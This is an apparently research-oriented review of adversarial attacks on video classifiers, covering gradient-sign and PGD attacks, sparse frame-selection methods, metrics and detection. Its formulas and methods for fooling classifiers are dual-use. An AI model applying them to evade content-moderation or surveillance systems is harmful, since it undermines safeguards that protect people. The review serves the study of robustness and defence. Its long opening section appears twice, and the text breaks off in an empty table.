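# Adversarial attacks on video recognition models: sparse perturbations, frame selection and human imperceptibility

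## How video classifiers work and what an attack on them changes

An adversarial attack on a video classifier is a deliberate, usually small, change to a video that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked video and the original. In a typical case from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) changed some of the pixel values in a clip of a crawling baby, and a network that had labelled the clip correctly then labelled it "PlayingBasketball". The printed frames from the two clips look the same. Researchers had already studied this weakness in image classifiers for several years, and Wei, Zhu and Su described their work as the first to extend that research to video.

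Such attacks could matter wherever software labels video without a person checking. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of video classifiers under attack, mentions evading content moderation and altering the action that a surveillance system recognises. Newer models are still vulnerable. Across the classifiers tested, a standard attack from 2016 succeeded on 93.0% of the videos that the models had labelled correctly.

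Unlike a single image, a video lets an attacker choose which frames to alter. Much of the research has aimed for temporal sparsity, which means altering as few frames as possible. Other research has focused on what viewers notice, which leads to different perturbations and tests.

### A clip as an array of numbers

Most classifiers take a short clip sampled from the video. The model receives the clip as an array with four axes: frames, height, width and colour. A common input in the early attack papers had 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, each between 0 and 255. That is four times the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for image classifiers. A full seven-second video at 320 by 240 pixels and 25 frames a second has about 40 million values.

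An attacker must choose a direction, up or down, for each value the attack may alter. An attacker who can compute gradients through the model gets all 602,112 directions from one backward pass. If the attacker can only submit videos and read the answers, testing one value at a time would take over 600,000 submissions for a single step. Practical attacks estimate many directions at once, but *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) explains that an accurate estimate needs more samples as the array grows, and each sample requires a query.

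### How models combine frames

The simplest design applies an image network to each frame and combines the results. Averaging the frame features is enough to produce a label, but it discards their order. In the version that early attacks targeted most, a convolutional network turns each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent network, often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes those lists in order while updating an internal memory. The standard example is LRCN, the long-term recurrent convolutional network. Because the recurrent network carries its memory from frame to frame, a change to an early frame can affect how it processes every later one.

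A 3D convolutional network processes space and time together. Its filters cover a small patch of the picture over several consecutive frames, so even the first layer can respond to motion. C3D uses such filters throughout. I3D, the "inflated" 3D network, extends the filters of an image network along the time axis, which lets it reuse what the image network has learned. Some versions of I3D add a second stream that receives optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between neighbouring frames. In a flow-based model, altering one frame in the middle of the clip changes two flow fields, the one from the previous frame and the one to the next.

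SlowFast runs two 3D networks at different frame rates. The slow branch receives a few widely spaced frames and has most of the capacity for recognising objects and scenes. The fast branch tracks motion, using several times as many frames but fewer features for each. Connections pass information from the fast branch to the slow one. An attacker who perturbs a frame that enters both branches therefore has two routes to changing the label, compared with one for any other frame.

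Video transformers, such as TimeSformer, ViViT and Video Swin, cut the clip into small patches and convert each to a vector. Attention layers then update each vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from other patches, including patches in other frames, and compute the weights from the content. Where attention spans the whole clip, a changed patch in one frame can influence any other frame in a single layer. Video Swin limits attention to local windows, so the influence spreads more gradually.

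A model's architecture family alone is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Averaging over several attacks, Plinskiy and colleagues measured success rates from 49.5% against TAdaFormer, a transformer with adaptive processing over time, to 76.9% against R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. But TSN, an older design that combines predictions from separate segments of a video, resisted attacks better than the transformer TimeSformer, with a success rate of 58.4% compared with 66.1%. The researchers suggest that how a model gathers evidence across frames matters more than whether it is a transformer. The test set had only 100 videos, so this suggestion needs further study.

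### What the attacker wants and can see

A classifier *F* assigns a label *F*(*x*) to a clip *x*, whose correct label is *y*. An untargeted attack looks for an altered clip *x*′ with *F*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack needs *F*(*x*′) to equal a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which takes far more queries to the model. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked C3D both ways on the same dataset and needed a median of 12,940 queries for an untargeted attack and 167,217 for a targeted one.

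Attacks also differ in what they require of the target:

- A white-box attack has the model's structure and parameters, and can compute gradients through it.
- A query-based black-box attack submits videos and sees only outputs. These may be scores, often just the top label and its probability, or the top label alone. With the label alone, most small changes produce no visible response at all.
- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a model that the attacker owns and then uses it on a different one. It works to the extent that two models make the same mistakes.

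*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes black-box attacks as harder to execute, with more queries and larger distortions. Papers use "black-box" for both query-based and transfer attacks, and some attacks combine the two. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, for example, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) computed gradients on their own model but kept altering frames until a second model, the target, misclassified the clip, so the attacker needs query access as well as a substitute model.

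### The gradient-sign attack

Nearly every method in this field builds on one simple step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Training gives a classifier a loss *J*(*x*, *y*), a number that is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attack holds the model fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

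$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*J* has one entry for each value in the clip, and the sign of each entry shows whether increasing that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the most that any perturbation within the same limit can achieve. Invisible changes can be enough to mislead the classifier because their tiny effects add up over 602,112 values.

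Changing fewer frames leaves fewer values contributing to the same sum. A sparse attack multiplies the step by a mask that is 1 on the chosen frames and 0 elsewhere, and one frame of the 112-pixel clip has only 37,632 values. To compensate, the attacker must change those values more or choose a frame where the gradient is unusually large. Frame selection is the search for such frames.

One step relies on a straight-line approximation that soon fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated it with a smaller step size α and recomputed the gradient each time:

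$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, however many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step. For a targeted attack, the formula replaces *y* with the target label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

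Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also lists it as I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. Plinskiy and colleagues used this 2016 attack, with 20 steps and a limit of 8 out of 255, to obtain the 93.0% figure above.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack more generally. An attacker has a set *S* of allowed perturbations and looks for the one that maximises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto *S*. When *S* limits each pixel separately, the projection is the clipping operation, and the update is the one above. PGD usually adds a random starting point. On small images, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points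 around each of several examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. They did not test video, but video attacks have adopted PGD with little change.

### Datasets and measures

Most tests use clips from three datasets of labelled human actions. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) introduced UCF-101, which has 27 hours of user-uploaded video, divided into 13,320 clips in 101 classes such as archery and typing. HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with 400 classes and at least 400 clips in each.

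Attack papers use only a small part of this material. In *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Wei and Li (2020) tested on 100 videos from UCF-101 and 50 from HMDB-51, so a single video moves the HMDB-51 result by two percentage points. Models with the same name also vary between papers. Their LRCN reached 75.4% accuracy on UCF-101, while the LRCN that Wei, Chen and colleagues attacked reached 64.9%. Small differences between results from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

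The fooling rate, or attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified videos that the attack makes the model misclassify. The query count is the number of times the attacker queries the model. Some papers report its mean and others its median, and they set different limits after which an attack counts as a failure. Wei, Wang and Yan point out that earlier papers averaged queries and perturbation size over successful attacks only. This makes an attack that fails on difficult videos appear to need fewer queries and smaller perturbations than it does, so they included failures as well.

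Mean absolute perturbation (MAP) is the average size of the change per pixel, normally on the 0–255 scale. Researchers use it to estimate how visible an attack is, but it is a crude measure because changing every pixel of a 16-frame clip by 1 gives the same MAP as changing every pixel of only one frame by 16. Wei, Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the average over the altered region alone. When they confined an untargeted attack to a fifth of each selected frame, MAP over the whole video fell from 3.69 to 1.59, but inside the altered region it rose from 3.97 to 8.72. Some later studies replace MAP with perceptual measures such as SSIM, which compares local structure, contrast and brightness.

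Sparsity is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because papers define it in opposite ways. If an attack changes 4 frames out of 16, Wei, Zhu and Su, and later Yan and colleagues, would report 75%, the share of clean frames. Inkawhich and colleagues would report 25%, the share of changed frames. Wei, Chen and colleagues count untouched pixels, so they would report 85% if the attack covered only 60% of each changed frame. Giving the number of changed frames and the clip length avoids the confusion.

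### Why change only a few frames

Papers offer three reasons for sparsity, and each is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

The most common reason for perturbing only some frames is to make the attack less visible. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) argues that perturbing every frame may compromise imperceptibility, and most researchers working on sparse attacks assume something similar. But the gradient sum above suggests that when fewer frames are altered, each may need a larger change. A low MAP doesn't show that these changes are hard to see, because it averages over the unaltered frames too. Tests with human viewers are needed to show whether one strongly altered frame is harder to spot than sixteen faintly altered ones.

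Perturbing fewer frames is also meant to make attacks more efficient. It can in the white-box setting, where Wei, Zhu and Su measured 2.85 seconds per iteration when computing changes for all 40 frames of a clip and 0.09 seconds for one frame. But an attacker with access to gradients can compute them easily enough anyway, so reducing the number of queries in black-box attacks matters more, and selecting the frames itself takes queries. Wei, Chen and colleagues found that their search for key frames used about 12% of all queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones. *TenAd* (2025), which proposes a different black-box attack, still lists the many queries needed for frame selection as a weakness of the approach.

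The remaining reason is insight into the model. If changing one frame changes the label, that frame may contain the evidence the model uses. Inkawhich and colleagues introduced salient frames with this in mind and ranked frames by the average size of their gradients. I think this is the most interesting of the three claims and the easiest to overstate.

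## How video classifiers work and what an attack on them changes

An adversarial attack on a video classifier deliberately changes a video, usually slightly, to make the classifier give a wrong label. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked video and the original is called the perturbation. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) give a typical example in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. A network correctly labelled a clip of a crawling baby, but labelled it "PlayingBasketball" after they changed some of its pixel values. The frames they print from the two clips look the same. Researchers had already studied this weakness in image classifiers for several years, and Wei and colleagues described their work as the first to extend that research to video.

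Such attacks could matter wherever software labels video without a person checking. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of video classifiers under attack, mentions evading content moderation and changing the action that a surveillance system recognises. Newer models are still vulnerable. Across the classifiers tested, a standard attack from 2016 succeeded on 93.0% of the videos they had labelled correctly.

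Unlike a single image, a video lets an attacker choose which frames to alter. Many researchers have tried to alter as few frames as possible, which is called temporal sparsity. Others have focused on what a viewer notices, which leads to different perturbations and tests.

### A clip as an array of numbers

Most video classifiers take a short clip sampled from the video, represented as an array with four axes: frames, height, width and colour. A common input in the early attack papers had 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colour channels, or 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, each between 0 and 255. That is four times the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, a usual size for image classifiers. A full seven-second video at 320 by 240 pixels and 25 frames a second has about 40 million values.

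An attack needs a direction, up or down, for each value it may alter. An attacker who can compute gradients through the model gets all 602,112 directions from one backward pass. If the attacker can only submit videos and read the answers, testing one value at a time would take over 600,000 submissions for a single step. Practical attacks instead estimate many directions at once. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) explains that an accurate estimate still needs more samples as the array grows, and each sample requires a query.

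### How models combine frames

The simplest design applies an image network to each frame and then combines the results. Averaging the frame features is one way to do this, but it discards their order. Early attacks often targeted a version in which a convolutional network turns each frame into a list of features and a recurrent network, often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes those lists in order while updating an internal memory. The standard example is LRCN, the long-term recurrent convolutional network. Because the memory carries information forward, a change to an early frame can affect how the model processes every later one.

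The filters of a 3D convolutional network cover a small patch of the picture over several consecutive frames, so even the first layer can respond to motion. C3D uses such filters in all its convolutional layers. I3D, the "inflated" 3D network, takes the filters of an image network and extends them along the time axis, which reuses what the image network has learned. Some versions of I3D add a second stream that receives optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between neighbouring frames. In a flow-based model, altering one frame in the middle of the clip changes two flow fields, the one before it and the one after.

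SlowFast runs two 3D networks at different frame rates. The slow branch receives a few widely spaced frames and has most of the capacity for recognising objects and scenes. The fast branch follows motion, using several times as many frames with fewer features for each, and passes information to the slow branch through connections between them. A frame that enters both branches therefore gives an attacker two routes to the label, while the other frames give only one.

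Video transformers, such as TimeSformer, ViViT and Video Swin, cut the clip into small patches and convert each to a vector. Attention layers then update each vector with a weighted mix of the others, including those from other frames. The weights depend on the content of the patches. Where attention spans the whole clip, a changed patch in one frame can influence any other frame within a single layer. Video Swin limits attention in each layer to a local window, so the influence spreads more gradually.

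Whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer is, on its own, a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Plinskiy and colleagues measured attack success rates, averaged over several attacks, from 49.5% against TAdaFormer, a transformer with adaptive processing over time, to 76.9% against R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. Attacks succeeded less often against TSN, an older design that combines predictions from separate segments of a video, than against the transformer TimeSformer (58.4% versus 66.1%). The researchers suggest that how a model gathers evidence across frames matters more than whether it is a transformer. They tested only 100 videos, so this explanation is promising but not yet established.

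### What the attacker wants and can see

A classifier *F* assigns a label to a clip *x*, whose correct label is *y*. An untargeted attack looks for an altered clip *x*′ that gets any wrong label, so that *F*(*x*′) ≠ *y*. A targeted attack needs *F*(*x*′) to equal one particular wrong label, which the attacker picks beforehand. Targeted attacks take far more queries to the classifier. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 12,940 queries for an untargeted attack on C3D and 167,217 for a targeted one on the same dataset.

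Attacks also differ in what they require of the target:

- A white-box attack has the model's structure and parameters, and can compute gradients through it.
- A query-based black-box attack submits videos and sees only outputs. These may be scores, often just the top label and its probability, or the top label alone. With the label alone, most small changes produce no visible response at all.
- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a model that the attacker owns and then uses it on a different one. It works to the extent that the same perturbation misleads both.

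*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes black-box attacks as harder to execute, with more queries and larger distortions. Papers use "black-box" for both query-based and transfer attacks, and some attacks combine the two. For instance, in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018), Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues computed gradients on their own model but kept altering frames until the target model misclassified the clip, which requires query access to the target as well as a substitute model.

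### The gradient-sign attack

Many of the methods in this field build on one simple step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A classifier has a loss *J*(*x*, *y*), a number that is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attack holds the model fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

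$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*J* has one entry for each value in the clip, whose sign indicates whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the largest increase possible when no value may change by more than ε. Invisible changes can be enough to fool the classifier because the clip has 602,112 values, and the tiny effects of changing each one add up.

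Changing fewer frames means that fewer values add to the same sum. A sparse attack multiplies the step by a mask that is 1 on the chosen frames and 0 elsewhere, and one frame of the 112-pixel clip has only 37,632 values. To compensate, the attacker must either change those values more or choose a frame where the gradient is unusually large. Deciding which frames to change, called frame selection, is a search for such frames.

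One step relies on a straight-line approximation that soon fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated it with a smaller step size α and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, however many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step. For a targeted attack, the formula replaces *y* with the target label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

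They called this the basic iterative method. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists it as I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. Plinskiy and colleagues obtained the 93.0% figure above with this 2016 attack, using 20 steps and a limit of 8 out of 255.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack more generally, as a search within a set *S* of allowed perturbations for the one that maximises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto *S*. When *S* limits each pixel separately, the projection is the clipping operation and the update is the one above, though PGD usually starts from a random point. On small images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several examples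 and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. They did not test video, but video attacks have adopted the method with little change.

### Datasets and measures

Most test videos come from three datasets of labelled human actions. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) introduced the dataset usually written UCF-101, which has 13,320 clips from 27 hours of user-uploaded video, in 101 classes such as archery and typing. HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with 400 classes and at least 400 clips in each.

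Attack papers use only a small fraction of the available videos. Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, tested on 100 videos from UCF-101 and 50 from HMDB-51, so a single HMDB-51 video changes the result by two percentage points. Models with the same name also differ between papers. Their LRCN reached 75.4% accuracy on UCF-101, while the LRCN that Wei, Chen and colleagues attacked reached 64.9%. Small differences between results from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

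The fooling rate, or attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified videos that the attack makes the model misclassify. The query count is the number of times the attacker queries the model. Its value depends on whether a paper reports the mean or the median, and on the limit after which an attack counts as a failure. Wei, Wang and Yan point out that earlier papers averaged queries and perturbation size over successful attacks only. This makes an attack that fails on difficult videos appear to need fewer queries and smaller perturbations than it does, so they included failures in their averages.

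Mean absolute perturbation (MAP) is the average change per pixel, normally on the 0–255 scale, and papers use it to estimate how visible a perturbation is. It is a crude measure because it does not reflect how the changes are distributed. A 16-frame clip has a MAP of 1 if every pixel changes by 1, or if every pixel in one frame changes by 16 and the other fifteen frames are untouched. Wei, Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the average over only the altered region. When they confined an untargeted attack to a fifth of each selected frame, MAP over the whole video fell from 3.69 to 1.59, but MAP inside the altered region rose from 3.97 to 8.72. Some later attacks instead use perceptual measures such as SSIM, which compares local structure, contrast and brightness.

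Sparsity is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because papers define it in opposite ways. Suppose an attack changes 4 frames out of 16. Yan and colleagues, like Wei, Zhu and Su before them, would report the share of clean frames, which is 75%. Inkawhich and colleagues would report the share of changed frames, which is 25%. Wei, Chen and colleagues count untouched pixels, so if the attack covers only 60% of each changed frame, their figure would be 85%. Giving the number of changed frames and the clip length avoids the confusion.

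### Why change only a few frames

Papers offer three reasons for sparsity, and each is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

The most common reason for perturbing only some frames is to make the attack less visible. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, argue that perturbing every frame may compromise imperceptibility. But altering fewer frames may not make an attack harder to see, because the gradient sum above suggests that each altered frame may need larger changes. A low MAP doesn't rule this out, since it averages over all frames, including the unaltered ones. Only tests with human viewers can show whether one strongly altered frame is harder to spot than sixteen faintly altered ones.

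Researchers also expect sparsity to save effort. It can in the white-box setting, where Wei, Zhu and Su measured 2.85 seconds per iteration when computing changes for all 40 frames of a clip and 0.09 seconds for one frame. But an attacker who has gradients can usually manage the full computation anyway, so saving queries in black-box attacks matters more. Choosing the frames uses queries too. Wei, Chen and colleagues found that their search for key frames used about 12% of all queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones. *TenAd* (2025), which proposes a different black-box attack, lists the many queries needed for frame selection as a weakness of the approach.

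The remaining reason is that an attack may reveal where the model finds its evidence, since changing a single frame is sometimes enough to change the label. Inkawhich and colleagues introduced the idea of salient frames with this in mind and ranked frames by the average size of their gradients. However, a successful attack shows only that the label is sensitive to that frame. The evidence for the correct label in the clean video could be spread over many others. In a recurrent network, changing an early frame may have a large effect simply because the memory carries the change through the rest of the clip, whatever the frame shows.

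## Limiting the number of changed frames with a norm penalty

A 40-frame clip has more than a trillion possible subsets of frames, so an attacker can't try them all to find the smallest that works. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei and colleagues instead made sparsity part of the optimisation. Their white-box attack on recurrent video classifiers such as LRCN lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label while minimising a norm penalty on the perturbation. This penalty is smaller for one large change to a single frame than for moderate changes to several. They released the attack in 2018 and published a revised version in 2019.

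### The objective and the penalty

Write *E* for the perturbation, *E*ₜ for the part of it in frame *t*, and *p*ᵧ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The attack looks for the *E* that minimises

$$\lambda \, \|E\|_{2,1} \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_y(X + E)\bigr)$$

The second term falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1 as the classifier's probability for the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Minimizing this term therefore lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A targeted version adds log(1 − *p*) for the chosen wrong label, which pushes that label's probability up. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the size of the perturbation and the drop in confidence. Unlike the gradient-sign attack, which limits the change to each pixel to ε, this objective has no per-pixel limit.

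The first term is the l2,1 norm. It takes the ordinary l2 norm of each frame's perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and adds the results over the frames:

$$\|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2$$

Two perturbations of a two-frame clip might fool the classifier equally well, one with l2 norms of 3 and 4 on the two frames and the other with norms of 5 and 0. The l2 norm of the whole clip is 5 in both cases, since √(9 + 16) = √25, so an l2 penalty is the same for both. The l2,1 norm, which sums the frame norms, is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so an l2,1 penalty is smaller for the perturbation that leaves a frame unchanged.

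The l2,1 penalty also discourages small changes to clean frames. If the perturbation norms of two frames go from (5, 0) to (5, 0.1), the overall l2 norm rises by only 0.001, so an l2 penalty barely discourages spreading a little perturbation into the clean frame. The l2,1 norm rises by the full 0.1, so this change lowers the objective only if it reduces the second term by more than 0.1λ. Within a frame, the penalty is an ordinary l2 norm, which doesn't push individual pixels to zero in this way, so the l2,1 penalty produces temporal but not spatial sparsity.

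The same property makes the gradient of a frame's norm undefined when the frame has no perturbation, because the formula divides zero by zero. Wei and colleagues therefore started every perturbation value at 0.0001 and let Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, shrink the perturbation on frames where it didn't help the attack enough to offset the norm penalty.

They also computed universal perturbations by averaging the second term over many training videos and looking for one *E* that worked on all of them. The result fooled the network on every training video and on 95.2% of test videos.

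### The temporal mask

An attacker who uses only the penalty can't choose in advance how many frames to change. Raising the penalty's weight λ reduces the number, but the exact count depends on the optimisation. Wei and colleagues therefore added a temporal mask *M*, with 1s for the frames the attack may alter, and replaced the perturbation *E* with *M* · *E* throughout the objective.

The attacker fixes the mask before the optimisation starts, so the method does not select frames by searching for vulnerable ones. In most of the experiments, the mask covered the first few frames. The 2019 version adds a test with randomly placed frames, in which the attack succeeded on the four clips shown. This is too few clips to estimate a fooling rate for random positions.

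The l2,1 norm matters much less once a mask fixes which frames can change. With a single unmasked frame, it is identical to the l2 norm because the sum has only one term, so the best-known result of the work, a 59.7% fooling rate from one altered frame, does not depend on choosing l2,1 over l2. With several unmasked frames, the l2,1 penalty can even reduce the fooling rate. When Wei and colleagues altered only the first *N* frames of a clip, the plain l2 norm gave better fooling rates. They explain that the l2,1 norm leaves some of those *N* frames nearly clean, so less of the perturbation's effect carries over to later frames. They used the l2 norm with *N* = 20 as the default for their later experiments.

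What the penalty did contribute was a clue about where to put the mask.

### How a change in early frames carries forward

Without a mask, the perturbation was concentrated at the start of the clip. In the crawling-baby example, its average size fell from frame to frame and was almost zero over the last 20 frames, yet the network misclassified those frames too. The preference for early frames must come from the network, because the norm doesn't depend on frame order. Perturbations of size (0, 5) and (5, 0) across two frames receive the same penalty.

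A recurrent network computes its memory *h*ₜ at frame *t* from the previous memory and the features *c*ₜ of the current frame:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, c_t)$$

Altering frame 1 changes *c*₁ and therefore *h*₁. Even if frame 2 is untouched, the network combines its features with the altered *h*₁, which changes *h*₂. The error can continue in this way to the end of the clip. These networks average over all the frames to label the video. A change in frame 1 can affect all 40 values in that average, while a change in frame 40 can affect only one.

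Wei and colleagues call this propagation, and they tested it on four clips by masking the perturbation in every frame after the eighth. The network still mislabelled the later frames. Since those frames were identical to the originals, the error can only have reached them through the network's memory. In one of the four clips, though, the network labelled the last four frames correctly.

If memory carries the error, networks with longer memories should be easier to fool. A plain recurrent network rewrites its memory at every frame, so older information tends to fade. LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler variant) have learned gates that can preserve it. When the first 20 of 40 frames were altered, the fooling rate was 100% for both the LSTM and the GRU and 95.2% for the plain network. Wei and colleagues concluded that long memory makes a network easier to attack.

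The order is as predicted, but the test is weak. The same attack succeeded on 87.3% of videos against a network with no recurrent layer, which just averages over frames. Such a network can't carry an error from one frame to the next, so when half the frames are changed, most of the success doesn't need propagation. A better comparison applies the perturbations computed on that network to the recurrent ones. They fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos, the GRU on 95.2% and the plain recurrent network on 84.1%. That gap is harder to attribute to the attack suiting one network better than another, though the three networks may differ in more than the length of their memory.

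### Fewer frames, larger changes

Wei and colleagues tested how sparse the perturbation could be by using the mask to reduce the number of altered frames in 40-frame clips from UCF-101. The first three columns below give their results, and the last is calculated from them.

| Frames changed, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Reported MAP | Average change in an altered frame, if MAP covers the whole clip |
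|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 | 77.3 |

The attack succeeded on every video even when it changed only 8 of the 40 frames. It began to fail with fewer than eight, and with only one changed frame it failed on about 40% of the videos.

MAP moved in the opposite direction, but the size of the change depends on how MAP is averaged. Wei and colleagues divide the total change by "the number of pixels", which could mean the pixels of the whole clip or only those of the altered frames. *TenAd*, the 2025 black-box attack, defines MAP over the whole clip. If the 2018 figures follow that convention, the single altered frame changed by an average of 77 grey levels out of 255. A change that large would be obvious, but Wei and colleagues report that the altered frame looks the same as the original. They also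 plot MAP separately for each frame. The figures are therefore probably averages over the altered frames only, which would mean the one-frame attack changed its frame by about two grey levels.

On either reading, altering fewer frames meant larger changes to each one. The average change to an altered frame was about 28 times as large with one frame as with all 40 on the more modest reading, and about 1,100 times as large on the other. Wei and colleagues noted the increase and called it reasonable, because a perturbation has to be large to spread to more frames. But they had given imperceptibility as a reason for sparsity, and by their own measure the sparse versions were more perceptible than the dense one.

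They did not test visibility with viewers. Their evidence is a set of printed frames, four pairs in the one-frame case, which they describe as indistinguishable. Two grey levels is a faint change, and they may well be right about the stills, but printed stills can't show whether a viewer would notice one altered frame between clean ones when the video plays. *TenAd* includes an example from a later, black-box sparse attack in which the altered frame visibly differs from its neighbours, and *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) rejects sparsity for a similar reason. The *TenAd* example was also judged from printed frames, by researchers proposing a rival attack.

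Software may detect sparse perturbations fairly easily, although Wei and colleagues expected them to be hard to detect as well. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a statistical detector on a sparse video attack, using 65 UCF-101 videos from two classes. The detector treats the 40 frames of a suspect clip as a sample and compares them with 40 frames from a clean clip of the same class, based on how widely the classifier's features spread and how they respond to added noise. It flagged 81.5% of the attacked videos and raised no false alarms. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to small shifts in many frames adding up to a strong signal, which suggests that a perturbation confined to one frame could still escape such a detector.

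### Moving pixels and searching for the best frame

The 2018 attack changed only pixel values and did not try to find the most vulnerable frame. Mu and colleagues addressed both limitations in 2021 with an attack called DeepSAVA, which also replaced the norm penalty with one based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

DeepSAVA alters a frame in two steps. It first shifts pixels slightly, using a separate horizontal and vertical displacement for each one, which can imitate the shake or rotation of a camera. Then it adds noise of the usual kind. The optimiser adjusts the displacements and the noise together to minimise

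$$\lambda \bigl(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{X}, X)\bigr) - \ell_{adv}$$

where *X̂* is the altered video and the last term rewards misclassification, as before. SSIM compares a small window *a* of the original frame with the window *b* at the same position in the altered one:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

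Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ with two subscripts is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 when the two windows are identical.

The reason for the switch is that even a small displacement can greatly increase a norm. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes many values by a lot, though a viewer may barely notice. The example that Mu and colleagues give shows a smaller effect than this argument suggests. An image with added noise had an SSIM of 0.92 and a norm of 3.72, while a version with both scaling and noise had the same SSIM and a norm of 4.12, about 11% higher.

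The frame to attack was chosen by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. Each trial here runs the gradient-based attack on one frame. The search uses the frames already tried to estimate statistically how the result depends on the frame, then tries the frame with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. On 100 videos, this matched the fooling rates of an exhaustive search through the frames and took 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

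The one-frame results on I3D were striking. Mu and colleagues attacked 200 UCF-101 videos of 40 frames and allowed at most 100 optimisation steps:

| Change to one frame | Fooling rate on I3D |
|---|---|
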